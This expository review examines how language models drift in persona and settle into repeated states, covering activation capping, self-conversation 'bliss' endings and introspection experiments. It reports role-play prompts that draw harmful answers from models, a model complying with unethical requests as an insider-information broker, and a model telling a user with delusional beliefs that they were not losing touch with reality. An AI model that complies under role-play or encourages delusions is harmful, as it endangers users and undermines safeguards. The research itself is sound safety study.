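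One of the team's examples suggests that a new kind of question can undo a shift. When they told Qwen to play a broker who deals in insider information, its position moved far from the Assistant, and it complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the position gradually returned to the normal range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

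The original instruction was still in the context, so earlier text doesn't always determine the model's manner. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor". But a model should return to an attractor after a disturbance without further help, and here the user kept asking the kind of question that favours the Assistant.

Position also predicted later behaviour to some extent. The team put the models into various roles with 2,750 first turns, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further a model was from the Assistant on the first turn, the more often it gave harmful answers on the second, with a correlation of 0.39–0.52, which accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while the others varied widely. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful.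 The role was still in the context on the second turn, so the correlation doesn't show that the internal position carried over.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. At chosen layers, they changed each activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 8, the minimum of 3 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. The cap therefore has no effect while the model behaves like the Assistant, whereas ordinary steering changes the activation all the time.

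The team set τ near the Assistant's typical position and applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that use a role to get harmful answers. Without the cap, 65–89% of such prompts worked, depending on the model. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, according to the paper, or by roughly 50%, according to Anthropic's summary of it. If 80% of the prompts worked without the cap, a 60% reduction would leave 32% working.

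The cap barely lowered the models' scores on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. However, the team chose the layers and the value of τ using these same prompts and tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on others. None of the four tests measures fiction or role-play, where it is appropriate for a model to move away from the Assistant end.

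The cap also helped in longer conversations. In one, a simulated user grew convinced that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without the cap, Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the team replayed the user's messages with the cap on, Qwen stayed cautious and did not encourage the belief.

This shows that position on the axis affects how a model behaves. It doesn't show that the position sustains itself, because the cap was on from the first reply and so changed all the text Qwen later reread. To separate the effect of the position from that of the text, researchers could leave the drifted replies in the context and turn the cap on only for the next reply. If they then turned it off and the model immediately returned to its drifted manner, the text would be enough to explain the drift.

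### Persistent habits and a loosely held character

The two studies seem to disagree. Simhi and colleagues find that earlier behaviour traps a model, which suggests that a model that starts out as the Assistant should be hard to move from that role. But Lu and colleagues find that training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant, its default character.

The disagreement mostly disappears if the model is only rereading the conversation. Earlier refusals of similar requests make another refusal likely, while intimate confessions make another intimate reply likely, which moves the model away from the Assistant persona. In both studies, the effect depended on the user continuing in the same way. Carry-over nearly vanished when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, and Qwen stopped reliably playing a criminal after some ordinary questions about investing.

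Instructions at the start of a chat can also have less effect as the text grows. Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Li and co-authors that models soon drift from an assigned character as they attend less to the instruction that set it. According to Ko and Geiping, the drift was significant within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model talked to itself.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *ContextEcho*, that text alone can shift a model's manner. They gave 23 models part of a long session recorded from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. For comparison, they gave the models meaningless filler of the same length. A model would typically say it had no preferences after the filler, but might pick Python after the real session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much a reply sounded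 like a standard assistant, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session.

Most of these models came from other companies and had taken no part in the session, so they couldn't have carried an internal state over from it. Reading the transcript was still enough to change their manner. Shuffled sessions and sessions about other work had a similar effect, so the exact course of the conversation didn't matter much.

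The size of the shift is uncertain. When the researchers extended the test to 57 sessions and used judges from five model families, the judges disagreed even about the shift's direction, and the combined average shift was only about 1% of the scale. They agreed more about which models shifted most. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 barely shifted.

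These sessions were about coding, and in Lu and colleagues' experiments, coding conversations kept the models near the Assistant. The two results may not conflict, because a model can state a favourite language without moving far along the axis. Ding and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, and when they steered a model along one such direction, the steering didn't reproduce the change in scores.

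### What a new conversation removes

Starting a new chat removes the model's earlier replies, the user's reactions to them, and the stored values that attention retrieves from both. If any of these kept a habit going, the habit should stop.

Laban and co-authors found in 2025 that models did 39% worse on average when users revealed a task bit by bit than when they gave it all at once, largely because the models guessed too early and then stuck to their guesses. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a program that detects this, writes a fresh statement of the task from the user's messages, and restarts from there. On a set of difficult coding tasks, the program raised the share of correct answers from 15.8% to 64.4%.

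The fresh statement has to be based on the user's messages alone. When the program could also see the model's earlier replies, it picked up their mistakes, and on two of three kinds of task it did worse than leaving the conversation unchanged. Telling it to ignore those replies didn't solve the problem. A user who asks a model that has gone wrong to summarise the chat, then pastes the summary into a new one, may therefore carry over the model's mistakes.

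Many coding agents replace older parts of a long session with a summary. Ding and colleagues looked at 169 of these replacements and found that, on average, they left the model's manner almost unchanged. A short reminder worked much better and didn't require a new session. But the reminder said that the model had no preferences, and the test questions were about its preferences.

A new chat can also remove information the model needs. In a test where models used software tools to solve customers' phone problems, deleting their earlier messages cut the success rate to 0%, because those messages contained the tools' results. In ordinary chats, Huang and colleagues found that about 36% of later requests made sense on their own. Deleting the entire history made replies much worse overall, but keeping a one-sentence summary of each earlier reply often worked better than keeping everything. These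 summaries did not seem to cause the same trouble as the task-rewriting program, perhaps because most of the replies they summarized contained no mistake.

Starting a new chat doesn't change the model's weights, so an answer that training made very likely is still very likely, and a missing emoji is still missing. The model also starts with the same default character, the same developer instructions and any memories the software saves between chats. If the user writes the same kind of messages as before, the model may well drift the same way again, as it did on average across Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations about emotional problems.

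## What happens when models are fed their own output?

In an ordinary chat, the user keeps adding text that the model didn't write. Researchers can remove this influence by connecting two copies of the same model, so that each copy's reply becomes the other's next message. After a short opening instruction, both copies read almost nothing but the model's own writing, so any slight tendency in it can build up.

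### Claude talking to Claude

Anthropic described the best-known case, the "spiritual bliss" conversations, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), its report on how it tested the model. The team ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each between copies of the model. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank space.

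Ko and Geiping apply the 90% figure to the whole progression, but Anthropic gives it only for the turn to consciousness. The endings varied more. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations, 96 times on average, while the most common emoji appeared in 65.5% of them. A few extreme conversations inflate some of the averages. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses.

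The copies also had no way to end the conversation. When Anthropic gave them one, they used it after about seven turns, usually after the expressions of gratitude but before the emojis and silence. The later stages may therefore be what this model writes when it has to keep replying past the point where it would have ended the conversation.

Opus 4 also reached the bliss state without an open-ended instruction. In automated tests that gave it a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations got there within 50 turns. One began with plans for hidden servers and laundering cryptocurrency and ended with Buddhist phrases about emptiness. But Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (August 2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reported that spiritual statements were rare in 1,160 simulated conversations with each of three Claude models, including Opus 4. Anthropic had updated its testing program since the earlier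 tests, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on the test.

### A new ending with each version

In April 2026, Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It again ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, varying the wording of an instruction to act freely.

| Model | Most common subject | Frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
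| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emojis sent back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Average emoji use fell from 1,306 per conversation in Opus 4.1 to 0.2 in Opus 4.5, and was 37 in Mythos Preview. All these models have the same basic design, so the way their conversations end must depend on something that differs between versions, most likely their training.

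With all the models, some conversations began with the copies inventing a small task. They dropped it within a few turns, then tried to end the exchange or drifted into repetition.

### Different models, different endings

In February 2026, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the experiment to other companies' models. Each model talked to itself for 30 turns from each of five opening prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." The endings differed greatly between models but were roughly the same across the five prompts:

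- GPT-5.2 designed procedures and documents, then revised them endlessly.
- Grok 4.1 Fast wrote strings of invented words in capital letters.
- Claude Opus 4.5 questioned its own honesty, said goodbye and exchanged blank messages. It then remarked that the silence had become a loop too.

The five prompts are almost the same, so similar endings are weak evidence that different starting points converge. A conversation that began with climbing is a better test. Two copies of GPT-5.2 gave sensible advice at first, moved on to scripts for settling arguments about how gyms grade their routes, and ended up both repeating "Grades are local."

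In the survey's next test, GPT-5.2 was given a long list of bans, including frameworks, protocols and decision trees. The conversation began naturally, but by turn 22 the model was building a branching system for choosing a ten-minute task. When it was given climbing as a subject along with the bans, it stayed on climbing in all three runs, but it still analysed each fall as a chain of mechanical failures, much as it had analysed procedures before.

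One reader questioned the Claude Opus 4.5 results. According to the post, the only system prompt (the developer's standing instruction to the model) was "You are a helpful assistant." But in the transcripts, both copies treated the conversation as one between two AIs from the start. The reader suspected that the experiment had used a different system prompt, which was still in the published code but switched off. The author replied to the reader's other questions but not to this one. If the prompt did tell the copies they were talking to another AI, that would be enough to explain why they discussed AI minds.

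The same reader challenged an ending in which one copy of Opus 4.5 wrote that it had been human all along. The message began with a marker that opens the user's turn, so the model may have started writing the user's side by mistake. The author had seen this ending only once. Another reader thought the five opening prompts themselves had a vaguely hippie tone, and suggested a more clinical instruction.

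### Two training stages, two kinds of loop

Olmo 3's developers publish versions of the model from different points in its training, so the survey could check when each kind of ending appeared. Early in training on example answers, conversations filled with safety policies and chains of postscripts, each offering more help. Later in the same stage, after 6,000 steps, every conversation became an exact loop in which the two copies sent the same paragraphs back and forth.

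After training on people's preferences, the copies wrote programming tutorials and fantasy stories that moved forward. Their conversations were richest early in reinforcement learning, covering subjects such as gene editing and the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four out of five conversations had become calm and nearly empty, with messages such as "Just being. Together."

So the exact loops appear mainly at the stage of training on example answers, and the calm exchanges during late reinforcement learning. With only five conversations per copy, it is uncertain exactly where each pattern begins and ends. The exact loops fit Karouzos and colleagues' finding that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in the same stage. They also found that preference training reduced variety in the version that answers directly, whereas the conversations here became more varied. Both results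 can be right, because a model could give similar answers to one prompt every time and still move from subject to subject within a conversation.

### Does bliss occur outside Claude?

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five conversations between copies of each of seven models, with 30 turns per copy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned each stretch of conversation to one of six phases. They counted the last two phases, spiritual convergence and reduction to symbols, as the bliss state. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it before the halfway point and stayed there, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

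Anthropic found no bliss endings in the 4.5 generation, but Sonnet 4.5 reached the state in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' study. The results probably differ partly because the definitions do. Anthropic counted long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues' last phase could also include a sparse exchange of symbols. The opening instructions also differed.

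The team argues that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue, not a particular model or prompt. The results only partly support this. Three of the seven models mostly stayed out of the state under the same instruction, so the model clearly matters. Every conversation began with that instruction and the word "Hello!", so the experiment couldn't rule out that the prompt matters too.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also put finished conversations into the context before asking harmful questions. Models with room to improve then gave safe answers more often, especially after conversations that had ended in bliss. But the bliss conversations mostly came from different models than the other conversations, and for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also helped.

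### How one model draws another

Ko and Geiping used a much more structured task. Seven models argued for or against statements on 20 controversial topics in 20-turn debates, facing both copies of themselves and other models. The researchers converted the text of each reply into a list of numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences were mainly in manner. They then compared the results.

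Debates between copies began in a shared region and moved apart, towards a different region for each model. To measure how separate these regions were, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own final replies:

S = average squared distance from A's endings to B's / spread of A's endings

For each model A, they used whichever other model gave the smallest distance. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. The paper treats any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score can never fall below 1, because the distance between the two sets includes the spread within each. Suppose A's debates end at 0 or 2 on a line, equally often, and B's do too. The average squared distance between an ending of A and one of B is 2, and A's spread around its average is 1. The score is 2, although the two regions are identical.

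Repeat runs are better evidence. Selected debates returned to similar regions in three separate runs, and the models still moved apart when both copies had a neutral role. Claude Haiku 4.5 also behaved consistently across studies. It commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model in these debates, and Anthropic found that the conversation was Haiku's main subject in half of its open-ended exchanges. This habit seems to come from the model, since debates on public policy have little in common with instructions to act freely.

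When two different models debated, Ko and Geiping drew a line from where model A ended with its own copy to where model B ended with its own. They then measured how far along this line A moved when it debated B:

pull on A = (A's ending with B − A's usual ending) · (B's usual ending − A's usual ending) / (distance between the usual endings)²

A pull of 0 means that A didn't move towards B, and a pull of 1 means that it moved all the way to B's position. The average pull was highest for GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.67, and lowest for Claude Haiku, at 0.27. Models also commented more on the conversation when they debated Haiku, so they seem to have picked up this habit from it.

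Some of this pull would appear even if B had no influence on A. A's movement and the direction to B are both measured from A's usual ending, so random variation in that ending makes the two directions look alike. If both models' endings varied equally around the same point, the formula would give about 0.5 on average. As a control, one could use a second debate between copies of A in place of A's debate with B and apply the same formula. On average, the two sides ended 24% closer together than their usual endings were, but pairs ranged from 68% closer to 1% further apart.

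### A bias that grows, or old habits that return

One explanation for these endings is that a slight bias grows as each reply becomes the next input. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares the bliss conversations to having an AI repeatedly copy its own images, which usually ends in caricatures of Black people. In Ko and Geiping's summary of the argument, each copy of Claude reflects its partner's positive tone slightly more strongly, and the increases add up.

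A simple rule shows how this could work. Suppose that a number measures how spiritual a reply sounds:

next reply = a × last reply + b

Here b is the model's own slight bias, and a is how much of the last reply's tone carries over. With b = 1 and no carry-over (a = 0), every reply scores 1. With a = 0.5, the score approaches 2, as in the rule x → 0.5x + 1. With a = 0.9, it approaches 10. Starting from zero, it reaches 5.2 after seven replies and 9.6 after thirty. If a is greater than 1, the score grows until something else limits it.

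In this account, the loop of text can have an attractor even if no single reply is extreme and nothing inside the model pulls its activations toward a particular region. The account also explains why models with different biases would end up in different places, and why Claude conversations that stopped after about seven turns had reached gratitude but not bliss.

Its weakness is that after seeing how a conversation ends, one can usually find a bias that explains it. A proper test would first measure each model's bias in single replies, then predict where its conversations will end. Not every tendency grows. When Ko and Geiping let two copies of a model discuss a topic without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a level typical of that model and didn't become steadily more extreme.

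The survey's author suggests instead that long self-conversations differ so much from a model's later training that the model gradually loses its assistant habits and returns to those it learned in pre-training, the stage that produces a base model. In support, the earliest Olmo copies often repeated single tokens, as a base model might, and later copies were more coherent.

Most of the endings fit this theory poorly. Postscripts offering help and GPT-5.2's endless procedures look like exaggerated assistant habits, and Olmo's calm exchanges became common only late in its training. The survey's author also warns that these states may only look like a return to base-model behaviour. The theory would gain support if conversations run with Olmo's base model in the same set-up ended like those of the finished model.

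The two accounts can also be combined. As a conversation moves away from the situations covered in later training, habits from earlier training might introduce a slight bias, which the exchange could then amplify.

### Similar texts, unknown activations

All the comparisons of model conversations described here used text. Anthropic counted words and classified subjects and endings, and the survey relied on transcripts. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used an AI judge and a program that, like Ko and Geiping's, turns text into numbers. Two spiritual conversations will score as similar on any such measure, whether or not the models that wrote them had similar activations.

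*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) examined internal features of Llama 70B. When prompted to keep attending to its own processing, the model reported having experiences, and features related to deception and role-play influenced whether it did so. The paper calls this an attractor state and compares it with spiritual bliss, but it studied one model responding to a prompt, not two copies replying to each other. Lu and colleagues also measured activations in their work on the Assistant Axis, but an AI model with a different role played the user.

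Qwen3 235B would be a good model to test, since it reached the bliss state and its weights are public. Researchers could record its activations during a self-conversation, then replace the last few messages with ordinary text on an unrelated subject. If the activations returned to the same region before the spiritual language came back, that would be some evidence for an internal pull. If they changed immediately and then simply followed the text, the text would be the simpler explanation.

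### How hard is a loop to move?

None of the self-conversation studies disturbed a settled conversation and compared it with an identical one left alone. Kaplanski ran this kind of test on GPT-4o mini, using loops simpler than a conversation. In his main experiment, the model continued a text, and each continuation became part of the text it read next. His work came closest to the standard tests for an attractor, although he too compared only texts.

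After an insertion of about 40 tokens, about half the runs ended in a different cluster from the matching runs without an insertion, compared with 35% by chance. Even a 400-token insertion raised the figure to only 67%.

The content of the inserted text also mattered. At 200 tokens, text written to fit naturally into the loop changed the ending in 54% of runs, while coherent text on another subject changed it in only 22–26%, no more often than chance. The model seems to have carried on with text that offered a plausible continuation and largely dropped text that didn't. If a loop sat in a basin with a fixed edge, one might instead expect the more foreign text to push the model further.

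A run can also end in a new cluster without having stayed there, so Kaplanski counted lasting departures separately. A departure counted as lasting if the run left its original cluster right after the insertion and was still outside it at the end. Inserting 400 tokens produced lasting departures in about half the runs when the loop kept its full history, but in fewer when it kept only its latest 12,000 characters. A stricter measure required the run to end in the first new cluster it entered. On that measure, the rate stayed near 16% for loops with the 12,000-character limit, while full-history loops needed about 1,500 inserted tokens to reach 50%.

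Such results depend on the length of the run. At 30 steps, the stricter measure was 51% with a 1,500-token insertion and 32% with a 2,000-token one, which made the larger insertion look less effective. After 50 more steps, the gap had narrowed, with figures of 53% and 46%. Most of the self-conversations stopped at 30 turns, so some may not have reached their final state.

### Why the memory rule matters

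Both kinds of loop received the same insertion. With limited memory, the inserted text usually dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, but with the full history it stayed, and the model could attend to it at every later step. An ordinary test for an attractor disturbs the system once and then leaves it alone. Keeping the insertion in the text is more like disturbing the system continuously, so the 75–80% of runs that departed at the largest doses don't measure how hard the original state was to leave.

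The limited loops are closer to a single push. They dropped the oldest text first, so everything from before the insertion was gone by the time the insertion itself dropped out. If a run ended in its original cluster after that, the model could no longer have been rereading the original text. An internal pull might explain the return, but so might the first few replies after the insertion. The model wrote those while the older text was still there, so they could have carried the original subject forward. To separate the two explanations, one could delete the insertion and everything before it immediately after the first new reply, and see whether the loop still returned to its original cluster.

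In another set of loops, each output replaced the previous text. These loops appeared extremely easy to redirect, mainly because Kaplanski's insertion also replaced the text, leaving the model nothing else to continue from. When the model could see the insertion for one step but its own output still became the next input, only 12–32% of runs ended in a different cluster. This change lowered that share by 60–80 percentage points, compared with 14–34 points in loops that kept adding to their text.

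A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reported a related effect in SmolLM-135M, a very small model, when its only input was its own latest output. When the input was limited to the last 64 tokens, the output kept varying for 100,000 tokens. At the same temperature but with the last 256 tokens as input, the output had become almost completely predictable by step 15,000 and never recovered its variety.

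## What do pictures of networks and landscapes explain, and where do they mislead?

Many people explain a stuck language model as a ball coming to rest in a valley, because a text loop that settles down after thousands of tokens looks similar. Others imagine a signal circling inside a network, or a dot that never leaves one corner of a map. Each picture is partly right but also suggests causes that don't exist in a language model.

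### Circles and lines

The usual diagram of a neural network shows units as circles, layers as columns of circles and weights as lines between them. This is a fair picture of the feed-forward parts. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on its line, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. If a unit receives 2 and 3 along lines with weights 0.5 and −0.2, its total is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

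Animated network diagrams often show a single path lighting up from left to right. In a real model, many units are active in every layer and several routes can contribute to one answer, as when Haiku reached "Austin" from "Dallas" both directly and through "Texas". Each circle in the diagram also appears to stand for one concept, but many units respond to several unrelated ones.

Attention doesn't fit the diagram because the lines have fixed weights, while the weight that an attention head gives to an earlier token depends on the text. The diagram therefore leaves out the connections that let a model copy its own sentences.

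In a network diagram, the lines run one way and each pass ends at the last layer, so a signal can't get trapped among the circles. The weights also stay fixed during a chat, however often the model repeats a sentence. Repetition can affect later passes only through the text and the cache of values that the model computed from it. Normally the model could recompute the cache from the text alone.

But researchers can break that link. Kelly's *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models* cites 2025 work by Belitsky and co-authors in which a single change to the cache shifted a model's reasoning over later tokens. In that case, the stored values held something that was not in the text.

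### Valleys and energy

In the landscape picture, the model's state is a ball, and a stuck model is a ball in a valley. The picture is good at showing that a small push wears off, while a large one can carry the ball over a ridge. Stable regions behave somewhat like this within a single pass through the layers.

But a landscape also has height, and a ball that rolls with friction keeps losing height until it stops. The mathematical counterpart of height is an energy function, a number calculated from the state that never rises from one step to the next. If the energy falls at every step until the process comes to rest, the process can't cycle, because returning to an earlier state would require the energy to rise.

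For example, the rule (x, y) → (−y, x) takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), then (−1, 0), then (0, −1), then back to (1, 0). No energy function could fall at all four steps, because the last step returns to the starting point. A picture of a valley can therefore illustrate a model that settles on one state, but not one that alternates between two paragraphs.

Under some conditions, attention does have an energy. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, studied a new version of the Hopfield network, a memory that restores a stored pattern from an imperfect copy. If the stored patterns are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the current state is ξ, the network updates the state like this:

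ξ_new = Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(β xᵢ · ξ)

As in the theory of clustering tokens, the result is a weighted average that favours similar patterns, more strongly when β is larger. Attention uses the same formula, with the current token as the state and the tokens it attends to as the patterns. The team proved that repeating this update never raises the following energy:

E = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ · ξ) + ½ ξ · ξ + constant

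The first term is low when the state points strongly towards a stored pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. Suppose that the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), β is 10 and the state starts slightly nearer the first pattern:

| Updates | State | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.217 |
| 1 | (0.88, 0.12) | 0.083 |
| 2 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.069 |

The network has recovered the first pattern almost exactly. If β is 1 instead, the state moves to (0.55, 0.45) and then towards (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two patterns. The energy can also have low points, which the team calls metastable states, at the average of a few similar patterns.

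The proof requires the network to repeat one update while the patterns stay fixed. A transformer breaks these conditions in several ways.

The Hopfield version changes only the state, as Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022) point out in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, but in a transformer the tokens that a head attends to also change from layer to layer. The Hopfield network also returns the same patterns that it compared with the state, while a transformer head uses one table of weights to compare tokens and applies another to what it retrieves. According to *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025), the Hopfield version matches a single head whose tables leave their inputs unchanged.

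Proofs that self-attention lowers an energy usually assume symmetric weights, a single head, and continuous change instead of separate steps, as Tomihari and Karakida (2025) note in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*. They relaxed the first two assumptions, but only under other restrictions on the weights and the starting tokens. Without such an energy, the state can oscillate. In the models they studied, which apply the same attention layer repeatedly, the best performers were near the boundary between settling and becoming unstable.

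The feed-forward part is a further obstacle. Even if it had an energy of its own, a step that lowered that energy could raise attention's. Suppose attention halves a number's distance to 0 and the feed-forward part halves its distance to 10. Starting from 4 and taking turns, they produce 2, 6, 3, 6.5 and so on, eventually alternating between about 3.3 and 6.7. Yang and colleagues proved that under certain conditions such a process ends up near the lowest point of the combined energy, which here is 5. The combined energy fell in their experiments with real data, but their proof covers a simplified transformer and leaves the case of general asymmetric weights unsolved.

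Another approach gives each layer its own energy. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) showed that attention and the feed-forward part can each be one downhill step if each shares certain weights internally. Models built this way, with around a hundred million parameters, could match ordinary ones. But standard models don't share those weights, and a common method of encoding word order complicates the derivation. Even with shared weights, a 32-layer model would take one step in each of 32 landscapes and might not reach the bottom of any.

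A process can have an attractor even if it has no known energy. In a language model, tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) shows that this restriction rules out the usual description of attention as movement down an energy, but also proves that the tokens in an idealised model still gather into one cluster.

Kelly calls the match between attention and Hopfield networks exact, and infers that attractors are built into the architecture. The formula for one update does match exactly, but the guarantee that a Hopfield network settles into a stable state doesn't apply to a full transformer. Kelly also accepts that the match concerns a single pass and doesn't establish attractors across tokens, where repetition happens.

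### Flattened maps

Papers about internal states often include a two-dimensional map with a dot for each activation. These maps can show real groupings. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs formed clearly separate groups in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa.

A flat map of activations has to leave out information, so it can misrepresent which activations are close together. For example, three activations might be A = (3, 4, 0), B = (3, 4, 12) and C = (6, 8, 0). A is 12 away from B but only 5 away from C. A map that drops the third number puts A and B at the same point, so C looks farther from A than B does.

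Principal component analysis, or PCA, is a more careful way to choose what to drop. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The map shows the first two. Distances on it can be shorter than the real ones but never longer, so dots that are far apart represent activations that are far apart. But activations whose dots coincide can also be far apart. If they differ by 0.2 along each of 4,094 dropped directions, the distance between them is about 12.8.

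The directions with the most variation aren't always the ones that matter most, as the swaps with the Jacobian lens showed. A few extreme activations can also dominate a map. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa, the first token's activation is much longer than the others and can hide the structure among them unless researchers leave it out.

Another common method, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together. It turns the distances from each activation into probabilities p that other activations are its neighbours, calculates similar probabilities q from the positions on the map, and moves the dots to reduce this cost:

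cost = Σ p log(p/q)

If two close neighbours have p = 0.1 but are so far apart on the map that q = 0.01, they add 0.23 to the loss. If two distant activations have p = 0.01 but are so close on the map that q = 0.1, the loss hardly changes. The method is therefore much better at keeping neighbours together than at showing how far apart distant groups are. It also adjusts its scale around each activation, so dense and sparse groups can appear about the same size. UMAP, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry* uses instead, keeps more of the overall arrangement but also depends on its settings.

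Tight clusters and the gaps around them on a t-SNE map are therefore not evidence of deep basins and barriers. Clusters are more convincing when researchers also find them in the original high-dimensional space, as Duan and colleagues did with their clusters of doubtful sentences.

### Asking the model why it is stuck

A user can also ask the model for an explanation. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues compared one such explanation with the model's internal steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

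Other models don't seem to use the schoolbook method either. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a method that resembles turning the hands of a clock. On a clock face with ten hours numbered 0 to 9, adding 9 to 6 means moving 9 hours forward from 6, which ends at 5, the last digit of 15.

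Haiku probably learned its explanation from the many texts in which people explain addition. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a model's explanation comes from a separate, later computation. That computation starts from the answer the model has already given and may not use whatever produced it. A model that explains its own loop has the loop in its context, so it can describe the repetition accurately without access to the cause.

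Some experiments suggest that models do have limited access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers could inject thoughts into them, then steered their activations towards a word such as "dust" and asked whether they noticed anything. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own output. At the best layer and steering strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. When nothing had been injected, the standard Claude models essentially never reported an injection.

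Strong injections made the reports worse. The model fixated on the concept instead of detecting it. For example, a model steered towards vegetables replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. A model as fixated as Golden Gate Claude might therefore be especially bad at reporting its fixation.

In another of Lindsey's tests, the researchers put the unrelated word "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model replied that the word was an accident. When they also injected a representation of "bread" into the model's activations from before the word, it replied that the word was intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the answer also depended on the stored activations.

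Attempts to reproduce the main result have had mixed outcomes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies, and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither reported an injection in the few trials where there was none. But they named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". The models seem to have detected something unusual without being able to identify it.

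Some of those reports may reflect a tendency to say yes. At many layers, the models were just as likely to report an injection into a different model as into themselves. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen sometimes agreed that it could feel its hands, though it reported injections into itself more often. An independent attempt on the same Llama model had no successes in 400 trials under Lindsey's stricter criteria, though it tried only two concepts and used a compressed copy of the model.

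*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a clearer failure in eight smaller open models, of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. When asked whether someone had altered their computation, none of the models did better than chance. The models contained the information, since a simple probe detected the changes with 75% and 96% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the change. A model trained specifically to report such changes got all 200 test cases right.

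A model's correct report about its internal state may be weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, so they may have been detecting anything unusual. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) altered the activations of one sentence out of nine and asked a 32-billion-parameter model which sentence had been altered. The model was right 90% of the time when the change was made at the first layer, but only 38% when it was made at the seventh. In an untrained network, a probe found the altered sentence 37% of the time, against 11% for guessing, so some of this information is easy to recover even before training.

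Training also affects what models report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that some features in Gemma 3 27B produce a default "no" when someone asks about an injection, and that features that respond to the injection suppress these default features. Removing the model's tendency to refuse raised its detection rate from 11% to 64% and its rate of false reports from 0% to 7%. A model may therefore deny that anything is wrong because of its training.

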